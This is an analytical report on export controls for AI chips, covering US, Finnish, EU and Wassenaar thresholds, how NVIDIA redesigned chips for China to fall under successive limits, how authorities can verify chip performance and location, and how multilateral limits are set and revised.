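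Buyers don't have to calculate the performance of a chip named on the list, but the prohibition isn't limited to those chips. The Bureau calls the list illustrative and applies the same presumption to any chip that meets the 3A090 parameters and comes from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A buyer considering a newer, unlisted model therefore still needs to know its performance. The Bureau sensibly advises companies to ask the supplier whether the necessary licences exist, but a supplier without them has a reason to answer vaguely.

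The guidance also makes independent checking easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises not to take action against anyone who obtains one of these chips solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for example by destructive testing. A university or a competitor can therefore buy an Ascend chip, measure it and publish the result, but it can't then use the chip in its own data centre.

### How much the authorities can check themselves

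Classification requests can take a while because the people who answer them may need outside help. In Finland, the time depends partly on how quickly the Ministry for Foreign Affairs receives the expert opinions it has requested.

There are signs of a bottleneck in the United States too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed much stricter limits on authorised status for designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026, partly to give the Bureau more time to process applications. Until the new deadline, a designer based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries can have this status if it gives the foundry information to pass on to the government. Afterwards it must also have applied for approval, and the status lasts only 180 days from the application.

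The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for opinions and 20 more approved designers. The new policy on chips for China was expected to add another 100 licence applications a year. These are modest numbers for a national licensing authority. But the delay is only weak evidence of a shortage of engineers, because a committee from several agencies vets each designer and also considers matters such as ownership and compliance history. Neither the American nor the Finnish authority says in these documents how many technical staff it has.

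The Bureau has left much of the technical checking to private companies. Foundries report every quarter on the chips they make for authorised designers, packaging companies attest to transistor counts, and laboratories test the chips bound for China. The Bureau says it does this because only a few foundries can make such chips and they are best placed to provide the information. This makes sense, but those companies earn money from the designers whose figures they check.

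Customs officers have fewer ways to check a system's performance than any of these companies. An officer at a port can compare the labels on a server with the parts list and the licence. Measuring TPP would require unpacking the server and supplying power, cooling and suitable software, which is hardly practical for a routine shipment.

### What someone can check after the sale

A chip's peak rating normally stays the same after it reaches its buyer, but the owner can move it, resell it or connect it to thousands of others. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on someone being able to verify the end use, detect diversion through other countries and notice buyers who combine weaker chips. The controls themselves don't provide the means to do these things.

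Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated how close each is to practical use. Cloud companies' billing records, which are available now, show which chips a customer used and for how long. But they don't cover machines a company runs for itself, and a customer can divide its work among several providers.

Electricity use can reveal a large computing site, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested what happens when the operator disguises the work.

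Counters inside the chip come closest to checking a performance figure. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. If a maker declares a peak of 375 trillion operations per second, the chip should do at most 1.35 million trillion in an hour, and a higher count would prove the declaration false. A lower count, like a lower measured speed, would not show whether the declaration is true.

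Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can tamper with them. Ansari therefore considers them suitable for cooperative companies but weak against a determined opponent.

Other researchers have proposed dedicated metering circuits that would stop a chip once it had used up a licensed allowance. In one design, 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors. A chip could spare that much space, but no working product exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the circuits, and that it would then take another four years before enough chips had them. The circuits would not be added to chips already in use.

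All of this assumes that the inspector knows where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, examined which checks would still work if a dangerous AI system needed less and less computing power. They were thinking more of international agreements than of export licences. They expect that finding hidden sites would become unworkable first. Inspectors could still monitor known sites, and governments could still track new chips because so few companies make them. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether states would let inspectors in, and it excludes consumer graphics cards.

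Current data on who owns AI chips and where they are is incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but the sites it identified from public sources and satellite images hold only 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a broader search would find more.

Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate to roughly 10,000 H100s. At the same ratio, the 758 or so H100s that reach the American limit for data centres serving Chinese companies would need less than 0.8 megawatts. A satellite could easily miss a site that small, so officials would have to rely on sales records, informants or the operator's own figures.

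## Recognising products designed to fall just below a limit

A manufacturer can design a product to fall just below a limit and still report its performance accurately. Between 2022 and 2025, NVIDIA designed several chips for China to stay under the American limits of the time, and the US government responded by changing its rules. The redesigns were legal and NVIDIA sold the chips openly, so this series of redesigns and rule changes is a good test of how well different kinds of limit work.

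| Chip | Based on | Altered feature | Limit it stayed under | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | A100 | Transfer rate cut from 664 to 464 gigabytes per second | 600 gigabytes per second (October 2022) | October 2023 rule |
| H800 (2023) | H100 | Transfer rate cut from 1,028 to 528 gigabytes per second | The same | October 2023 rule |
| H20 (2024) | H100 | TPP cut from 15,824 to 2,368 | TPP of 2,400 and performance density of 3.2 (October 2023) | Letter to NVIDIA, April 2025 |
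| H200 (licensed for China from 2026) | H100 | None, and its memory is faster | TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second (January 2026) | Still needs a licence |

### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 entry covered a chip only if it reached both limits, 4,800 for speed and 600 gigabytes per second for transfer rate. A designer can avoid this kind of entry by reducing whichever of the two matters less to the product.

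NVIDIA reduced its chips' transfer rate. The A100 has twelve direct links to other GPUs, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The A800, announced about a month after the rule, has eight. Its transfer rate is therefore 8 × 50 + 64 = 464 gigabytes per second, including 64 for the connection to the server. Its TPP is 4,992, the same as the A100's. The H800 followed in 2023, with links totalling 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900 and a TPP more than three times the limit.

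Slower links reduce training speed by less than these figures suggest. Suppose H100s training a model alternate between 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 milliseconds of exchanging results over their direct links. The exchange would take 45 milliseconds over an H800's links, so each round would take 125 milliseconds instead of 100. Links that are 56% slower therefore make training only 20% slower. The slowdown is even smaller if the program exchanges some results while it calculates others. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, this way on 2,048 H800s, setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication.

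The rule did not cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and NVIDIA did not reduce it. Running a trained model that fits on one chip doesn't use the links between chips, so an H800 was as good as an H100 for that work.

NVIDIA also cut 64-bit speed from 67 trillion operations per second in the H100 to about 1 trillion in the H800. This made no difference under the chip entry, but it lowers APP. A server with eight H800s and two Xeons has an APP of about 6.5 WT, of which the H800s contribute 2.4 WT, while the H100 server with the same Xeons has 164.6 WT. NVIDIA presumably wanted to avoid the older computer controls as well, and AI customers had little use for the 64-bit circuits.

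### The same chips under a text that keeps the 600 gigabyte condition

Finland's national entry still covers only chips that meet both a TPP threshold of 6,000 and a transfer-rate threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, which is 4,992 if only the inputs count and 9,984 if a 32-bit output counts too. The entry doesn't cover the A800 under either figure, because the chip's transfer rate is only 464 gigabytes per second. The H800 is also outside the entry because its transfer rate is 528, although its TPP is more than two and a half times the threshold.

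The H20 has the H100's full transfer rate of 1,028, so whether it is covered depends only on its TPP. The chip does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368 when calculated from the input length. The Finnish calculation uses the output length, so with a 32-bit output it gives 296 × 32 = 9,472. Read literally, the Finnish entry therefore covers the H20 but not the H800, which does AI arithmetic more than six times as fast.

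The EU entry of November 2025 has no transfer-rate test and gives the opposite result for both chips. An exporter in Finland has to apply both lists, so the H800 needs a licence anyway. Neither text covers the A800 unless an authority also counts its ordinary arithmetic units under the EU entry.

### Performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer-rate condition to cover chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Commenters had told the Bureau that the 2022 notes allowed several ways of calculating the speed, so it also wrote the current definition of TPP.

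Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the Bureau added a second test to stop buyers from simply using more chips with a lower TPP each:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic silicon made with non-planar transistors. A maker therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old process.

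The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4. If a designer divided it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is under 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4 and the rule would still apply. To avoid the density test, the designer would have to divide the H100 into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,582.

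The rule uses the two figures together for chips designed or marketed for data centres:

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The 2023 rule was more lenient for items under 3A090.b. An exporter could ship them to China without a licence if it notified the Bureau and the government didn't object within 25 days.

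This structure is much harder to design around than the 2022 one. In 2022, lowering one feature was enough, but since 2023 a chip has had to stay below every line in the table.

A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090D, NVIDIA's graphics card for China, has a TPP of about 4,700 and a density of about 7.7. It would fall under 3A090.a if it were designed or marketed for data centres, so its status depends on the maker's intentions and marketing, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

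Buyers may not share those intentions. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, cite press reports of Chinese data centres using the RTX 4090 for AI. NVIDIA blocks direct communication between these cards, but only in its driver software. The American start-up Tiny Corp released a modified driver that removes the block.

### The H20

NVIDIA's next three data-centre chips for China avoided the limits in the table, each falling just below a different one.

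| Chip | TPP | Die area (square millimetres) | Performance density | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 has the same die area as the H100, but most of its arithmetic circuits are disabled. Disabling them lowers the TPP, and it also lowers the density because disabled circuits still count towards the area. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, and factories can't print a single piece of silicon much larger than 850 square millimetres. The H20 was therefore close to the fastest chip that NVIDIA could make from one piece of silicon without the entry covering it.

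NVIDIA's H20 has more memory than the standard H100, 96 gigabytes instead of 80, and reads it 19% faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second. It also has the full 900 gigabytes per second of direct links, because link speed was no longer a criterion in the 2023 rule.

### Why memory bandwidth matters for running a model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to read all the weights that the model uses from memory. Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes, answering one user:

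- **Memory.** An H20 can read 70 gigabytes 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 times per second. An H100, at 3,350 gigabytes per second, manages 48.
- **Arithmetic.** Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 140 billion operations. An H20 could do enough for about 2,100 tokens per second, and an H100 enough for about 14,100.

The H20 generates 57 tokens per second and the H100 generates 48, although the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of both chips, so nearly all of the H100's extra arithmetic capacity is idle.

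An operator can use more of a chip's arithmetic capacity by serving several users at once, since the chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. In this example, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 users. Beyond that, its arithmetic capacity limits it, while the H100's total output keeps rising until it serves about 295 users. The calculation leaves out the data that the chip stores for each conversation and must also read for every token. This data takes up memory and bandwidth, so in practice the H20 can stay ahead with more users than the calculation suggests, especially when conversations are long.

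Training a model and processing a long prompt are different, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight many times after reading it. Arithmetic speed usually limits this work, so a buyer needs between six and seven H20s to replace one H100.

TPP was therefore a fair measure of the H20's training performance but a poor measure of how well it could serve users. This gap tends to grow because memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while their dense 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed increases about 130-fold in a decade and memory bandwidth about eightfold.

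### The 2025 measures

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its transfer rate to other chips, or a combination of the two. Press reports gave the limits as 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for transfers between chips, or 1,700 for the two combined.

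NVIDIA responded with another chip, the RTX 6000D, a 2025 product for China. Its reported memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, 0.1% below the reported limit. This time the limits didn't include memory capacity, which determines how large a model can fit on one chip.

By August 2025 the US government had reversed course and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of NVIDIA's revenue from it, but the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. The April measure remains a problem for classification because it took the form of a letter, which binds the company that receives it. Nobody can discover such a requirement by comparing a data sheet with 3A090.

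### The January 2026 rule

The next change loosened the controls. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee. The January rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the United States raised tariffs on semiconductors at the same time, using the same performance thresholds.

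The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic performance but has faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. In this case the government seems to have set the limits to fit existing products, since the MI325X is just under the TPP limit and has a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second.

Several conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule make a purpose-built chip less attractive. The most effective one caps the total TPP of a model shipped to China and Macau at half the total its maker has shipped to American customers. A company that has sold 100,000 of a chip in the United States can send at most 50,000 to China and Macau. If it designed the chip only for China, the cap is zero because the chip has no American sales. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when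 the Bureau published it.

The Bureau's memory definition counts the bandwidth to all working memory, inside or outside the chip's package, so a maker can't get under 6,500 by moving some of the memory elsewhere on the board. But it excludes memory that the chip reaches through an interconnect, if the maker already counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Neither interconnect bandwidth nor memory capacity has an upper limit, so a designer could in principle use this exception to attach more fast memory. Officials would see the figures in the application, though, and could refuse the application.

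Few chips have been shipped under this policy. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, had told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described a growing group of licensed buyers but continued scrutiny in Beijing as well as Washington. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

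The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

### What applies in December 2026

Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in the November 2026 rule doesn't include the January review policy, so that policy appears to remain in force. For exports from the United States to China, the position of each chip is then as follows:

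- **A800, H800 and H200.** All three are over the 3A090.a limit of 4,800 and need a licence. The Bureau reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets the January conditions, and otherwise presumes that it will refuse.
- **H20.** The chip is below every line in 3A090. The licence requirement comes from the 2025 letter, so an exporter should ask the Bureau whether that still applies.
- **Blackwell Ultra.** Its TPP of about 60,000 is far above 21,000, so the presumption of denial applies.

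The January policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from a third country, and sales to the foreign offices of Chinese companies, still face a presumption of denial.

A buyer can't avoid the licence requirement by using a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, the requirement has applied to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever they are, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Restrictions on renting computing power came later. The Bureau advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position for large data centres.

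### Signs in the specifications

One useful check is to divide each of a chip's figures by the same figure for the product it is derived from. If the chip was designed around a limit, one figure is much lower than the original's, usually the one the rule measures, whereas an ordinary cheaper model is normally a little lower on all of them.

| Share of the original chip's figure | A800 (A100) | H800 (H100) | H20 (H100) |
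|---|---|---|---|
| AI arithmetic (TPP) | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Transfer rate | 70% | 51% | 100% |
| Memory bandwidth | 100% | 100% | 119% |

Other signs are a figure within a few per cent of a limit, a launch soon after a rule change, and sales in only one country. None of them changes the classification. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 is below 2,400 whatever its maker intended, and a licensing officer who thinks the limit is wrong can't change it for one product. The signs are more useful for deciding which chips to test and for advising the people who write the limits on what to review next.

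### Are hardware limits futile?

Gupta and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that this approach has failed. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. It performed about as well as the best openly available models of the time, and Tencent states in its project description that it trained the model on H20s.

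The researchers checked how much they could have learned from Tencent's published code alone. The training scripts use NVIDIA's communication library, which rules out AMD chips. They use a 16-bit number format that NVIDIA's GPUs have supported only since the A100's generation. They also let GPUs exchange data directly over a network, a function that NVIDIA reserves for data-centre products. Only a handful of chips meet all these conditions, including the A100, the H100 and the H20. The identification of the H20 therefore depends on Tencent's statement that it used that chip, because the code is also consistent with the use of smuggled H100s.

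*Whack-a-Chip* also lists restricted chips in other Tencent work. The company ran experiments for an image model on A100s, and a team linked to it used eight H100s for a model that generates video games. The paper describes how companies can get such chips by stockpiling them before a rule takes effect, buying them through intermediaries or illegal markets, or renting them. It cannot establish which method Tencent used, and A100s bought before the 2022 rule were legal.

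They argue more broadly that better software makes up for weaker hardware. Tencent's model activates only some of its parameters for each token, uses short number formats and spreads its data across many GPUs. This is a problem for any fixed limit, since the same TPP supports more capable AI each year. But companies with unrestricted chips can use these techniques too, so the techniques don't by themselves close the gap between those companies and the ones limited to weaker chips.

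The evidence is weaker than the paper's subtitle, *The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls*, suggests. We can't tell from one successful model how many chips Tencent used, what the model cost, or what Tencent would have built with H100s. The paper also gives the H20 three-quarters of the H100's performance, but by NVIDIA's specifications it has 15% of the arithmetic performance and 119% of the memory bandwidth. With the correct figures, training on H20s looks more impressive as engineering but also much more expensive, which is roughly the most that can be expected from a control of this kind.

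Aarne and Petrie take a more favourable view of limits. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), they propose that states fit AI chips with security processors that can prove how the chips have been used. Any such scheme needs a threshold to determine which chips it covers. They regard technical thresholds as "always imperfect, but still feasible", and want states to monitor and renegotiate them. They recognise that someone could stockpile legal chips without the processors and build a large cluster. But they think small amounts of unregistered computing power wouldn't defeat the scheme's purpose, because the most powerful models carry most of the risk.

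For training chips, the 2023 American definition largely ended legal avoidance and left mainly smuggling, which is a problem of enforcement and not of where the limit lies. After October 2023 NVIDIA could no longer sell China a chip with an H100's arithmetic performance without a licence, and it didn't find a redesign that avoided this requirement. Legal avoidance continued with chips for running models, because the H20 was legal until April 2025 and better than an H100 at some of that work. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026, although Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau now makes contestable claims about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal.

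Events since *Whack-a-Chip* fully support neither side. The US government restricted the H20, as the paper's authors had expected, and NVIDIA designed another chip to comply. The government then chose to license a much faster chip. The limits were more effective than "futility" implies, and political decisions changed what China could buy more than any redesign had.

### How large a gap the rules create

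Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the January 2026 change reduced the gap between the best controlled chip and the best one available to restricted countries from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Comparing TPP gives the same ratios. NVIDIA lists the server version of Blackwell Ultra at about 14,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 56,000. That is 23.6 times the H20's TPP and 3.54 times the H200's. Both the H20 and the H200 have needed a licence for export to China since April 2025, so neither is freely available there.

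The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure:

| Blackwell Ultra compared with | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest TPP | 23.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 17 times | 2.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 times | 1.7 times |

The first row fits a buyer who can use 4-bit arithmetic, which neither of the older chips supports in hardware. The second row fits better for a company that trains models in 8-bit formats, and the third for one that serves a few users at a time. By the measure in the third row, the H20 was never far behind, and the change to the H200 made little difference.

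If the limit stays at 21,000, licensed buyers will also fall further behind each time NVIDIA releases a new generation. Rubin, for example, does dense 8-bit arithmetic 8.8 times as fast as the H200.

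## Setting and revising a threshold that many states will apply

The United States set or changed its limits on AI chips for China four times between October 2022 and January 2026 without needing another government's consent. Any of the 42 participating states can block a change to a Wassenaar limit. The process is slow, but it puts competing manufacturers in different countries under the same limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) cites this "level playing field" as a benefit of adopting the agreed changes in American rules.

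### From a proposal to a law

In the founding document of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), the states promised to review their lists regularly in light of new technology and their own experience. A change starts when one government proposes it. Technical experts from the states discuss the proposal during the year, mainly in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands chaired in 2026. The plenary adopts it in December if no state objects. States then translate the text and make it binding through their own national procedures, as Expertise France, a French government agency, describes for the munitions list.

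Not every state takes part in the technical argument. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018), a study of how the control regimes amend their lists, reports that many smaller countries may only ever be represented by a diplomat from their embassy in Vienna. That diplomat often has to follow other organisations too, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. So a limit on computer speed probably comes from the few governments with a computer industry, and the others decide whether they can accept it.

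The EU has no vote. Its officials attend with the delegation of the country that holds the EU presidency. That country then has to defend the EU's needs as well as its own, which one delegate described as having "one arm tied behind your back".

In the latest round, the EU took 350 days to turn the agreed list into law, from the end of the plenary on 4 December 2025 to publication on 19 November 2026. The Commission adopted its text on 14 September, 284 days after the plenary ended. The Council and the European Parliament then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists six earlier updates since 2021, which took nine to thirteen weeks from adoption to publication.

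A government that made a proposal early in 2025 would therefore have waited nearly two years for it to bind European exporters. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of AI chips doubled every 1.43 years. If that pace continues, the best chip becomes about 2.6 times as fast during such a wait. A limit proposed at half the speed of the best chip would then be only about a fifth of the speed of the new best chip when it took effect.

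### The computer limit since 2006

The states have raised the APP limit in 4A003 seven times.

| Limit | Agreed at the plenary of | In American rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 WT | December 2005 | April 2006 |
| 1.5 WT | December 2009 | 2011 |
| 3 WT | 2010 or 2011 | By December 2012 |
| 8 WT | 2012 or 2013 | By May 2015 |
| 12.5 WT | December 2015 | September 2016 |
| 16 WT | December 2016 | August 2017 |
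| 29 WT | December 2017 | 2018 |
| 70 WT | By December 2022 | By April 2024 |

The limit rose 93-fold, from 0.75 to 70 WT, over the 17 years to December 2022. On average, it grew about 31% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years over a similar period, so the limit broadly kept up with them.

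The APP limit has apparently not changed since. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists an editorial change elsewhere in 4A003 but none to the limit. If the limit had kept rising at the earlier rate, it would have reached about 200 WT by December 2026. The eight-GPU H100 server, at 165 WT, would then be outside 4A003, but the Rubin rack, at 720 WT or more, would still need a licence.

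The limit for design software and technology has risen less evenly. It went from 0.6 to 1 WT after the 2014 plenary, then to 6 WT after the next one, and has since reached 24 WT.

States can also relax a control without changing its limit, so comparing only the limits from year to year won't reveal every change. In December 2014 they left the computer limit at 8 WT but deleted the requirement to add up processors with separate memories. The Bureau said this simplified the note and focused it on the more capable shared-memory systems. For a machine like the Cray XT3, the deletion mattered far more than any of the seven increases in the limit.

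### Why the states raised it

The public explanations give few reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) cites technological advances for some of the related figures, but for the reasons behind 12.5 WT itself it refers to a report that the President sent to Congress on 1 June 2016.

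The US defence authorisation act for 1998 requires the President to submit a report justifying any change in the performance level above which computers for tier 3 countries need a licence, 60 days before making the change. The act refers to composite theoretical performance, but the government kept applying the act after APP replaced that measure.

The 60-day wait for Congress explains little of the delay. In 2016 the new limit took effect 111 days after the report to Congress. The report on the increase agreed at the December 2009 plenary did not reach Congress until 7 February 2011, 14 months later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the increase that year. Preparing the case seems to take longer than waiting for Congress. The Bureau also has to adjust other figures that depend on the limit, such as those for licence exceptions and for reports on where large computers end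 up.

Another reason for relaxing a control is foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get equivalent goods from countries that don't apply it. A licence requirement then reduces exporters' sales without keeping the goods from anyone. The best-documented case in these rules concerns machines that etch circuits into silicon with plasma. In 2015 the Bureau concluded that equivalent machines were available in China and made the American ones easier to export to civilian buyers there. The Wassenaar states deleted the entry that December.

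Ten years later the EU added a new entry for dry etching equipment, 3B501.k. It may well cover more advanced machines than the old entry did, but it suggests that a finding of foreign availability holds only for the technology of its time, and that restoring a control can take much longer than removing it.

Foreign availability is harder to judge for AI chips because buyers want them by the thousand. Even if a comparable chip were on sale in China, officials would still need to know how many its maker could produce.

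Sometimes states drop a control because they were wrong about the item. In December 2015 they removed certain seals and gaskets from the list after tests showed that the fluorine in them did not give them unusual resistance to heat and chemicals.

### When one state objects

Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *EU updates dual-use control list*. The memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) says only that the export control regimes made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult.

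The Commission's version fits the record better, since the plenaries kept agreeing on some changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders for 3D printing. The December 2025 statement reports that the states updated several entries and removed controls on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. Neither statement mentions computers or AI chips. Neither identifies who objected to what, so outsiders can't reconstruct the dispute over any particular entry.

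Russia could block changes to a list that it did not treat as binding. *Revising Export Control Lists* reports that Russia and Ukraine regarded the dual-use list as a reference list, not a control list. The lists are only politically binding, as SIPRI notes, and each state decides how to apply them.

A veto on a new entry keeps the technology off the list, but a veto on raising an existing limit makes that control stricter over time, because the limit covers more and more ordinary machines as computers get faster. There is no public evidence that anyone has blocked an increase in the 70 WT limit, but a long deadlock would have the same effect as a decision to keep the limit where it is.

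States also have more freedom to tighten controls than to relax them. They agreed in 1996 to control everything on the list, so a government that raised its own performance threshold for computers would break that commitment, but it could add AI chips to its national controls without breaking it.

The Republic of Korea chairs the plenary in 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year. The Arrangement does not appear to have published any results from the December meeting by 5 December.

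### What other states did instead

Several governments put the missing controls into their own law. Hogan Lovells lists France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* adds the United Kingdom. The governments worked from similar proposals but at different speeds, and most of the early lists focused on quantum computing and chip-making equipment.

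| | Start of these controls | Entry for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2023 | Apparently not in the first list |
| United Kingdom | April 2024 | Not at first; later 3A501 and 4A507 |
| Finland | September 2024 | Yes, 3A901.c and 4A902 |
| EU | November 2025 | Yes, 3A501.a.16 and 4A507, extended in November 2026 |

Finland controlled AI chips 14 months before the EU as a whole did, and nearly two years after the first American rule. For those 14 months, a company could in principle have avoided the Finnish control by exporting from a neighbouring EU country. EU law remedies this only partly, because each member state chooses whether to apply another's controls. Under Article 10 of the dual-use regulation, a member state can require a licence for items on another member's national list, and the Commission publishes the lists together for this purpose, as Lester explains.

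In September 2024 the United States gave other governments a reason to match its controls by introducing a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. It lets exporters send certain quantum, chip-making and metal-printing items without a licence to countries that the US government considers to have equivalent controls. The arrangement doesn't require a plenary or a treaty, but the US government alone decides whose controls are equivalent. The exception doesn't cover AI chips under 3A090.

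The EU's own solution depends on an ambitious reading of its law. The Commission can update the EU list only to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the control regimes. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission considered this enough, even though the Arrangement had not added the items to its list, and adopted the new entries on 8 September.

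The Commission's method was quick and gave 27 countries the same text. It also stretches the idea of a regime commitment, because the regime had agreed to nothing. Cyprus, one of the 27, is not a member of the Arrangement. A company challenging a refused licence for an AI chip could start by questioning whether a regime commitment existed. The Commission did the same again in 2026, so it evidently regards the method as settled.

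*Technical Proposals*, an annex on a Latvian government website, looks like an earlier draft of the 2025 additions. It numbers its entries in the Wassenaar style and has the same limit of 6,000 for total processing performance (TPP) and the same faulty 16-bit example.

The annex also contains an alternative test that the 2025 EU entry left out. It covers chips designed or marketed for data centres that have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. Its TPP is below the 6,000 limit, but the chip would be controlled under the alternative test. The document is undated, and this wording may be a leftover that the drafters meant to delete. Still, an exporter of A100s should check whether the 2026 version of 3A501 includes a similar test.

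### Ways to keep a limit current

States could write future threshold increases into the text, as the United States has done with the transistor counts that foundries use. The main advantage is that the threshold keeps rising even in years when the states agree on nothing. The drawback is that the drafters have to guess the pace years ahead.

The guess matters. Suppose the EU's limit of 6,000 had started rising in November 2025. If it rose 31% a year, the historical rate for APP, it would pass the H100's TPP of 15,824 in mid-2029. If it doubled every 1.43 years, as the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs has, it would do so in late 2027. In either case, chip designers would know the date in advance and could plan products around it.

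A Wassenaar validity note ends a particular entry on a set date unless the states renew it. According to *Revising Export Control Lists*, three were active in 2012, and states use them when they need to change a text before they have fully considered its effects. The lists have no general expiry rule. Because renewal requires consensus, any single state can end a control that has an expiry date by refusing to renew it, so validity notes would be a poor choice for AI chips while Russia and the other members disagree.

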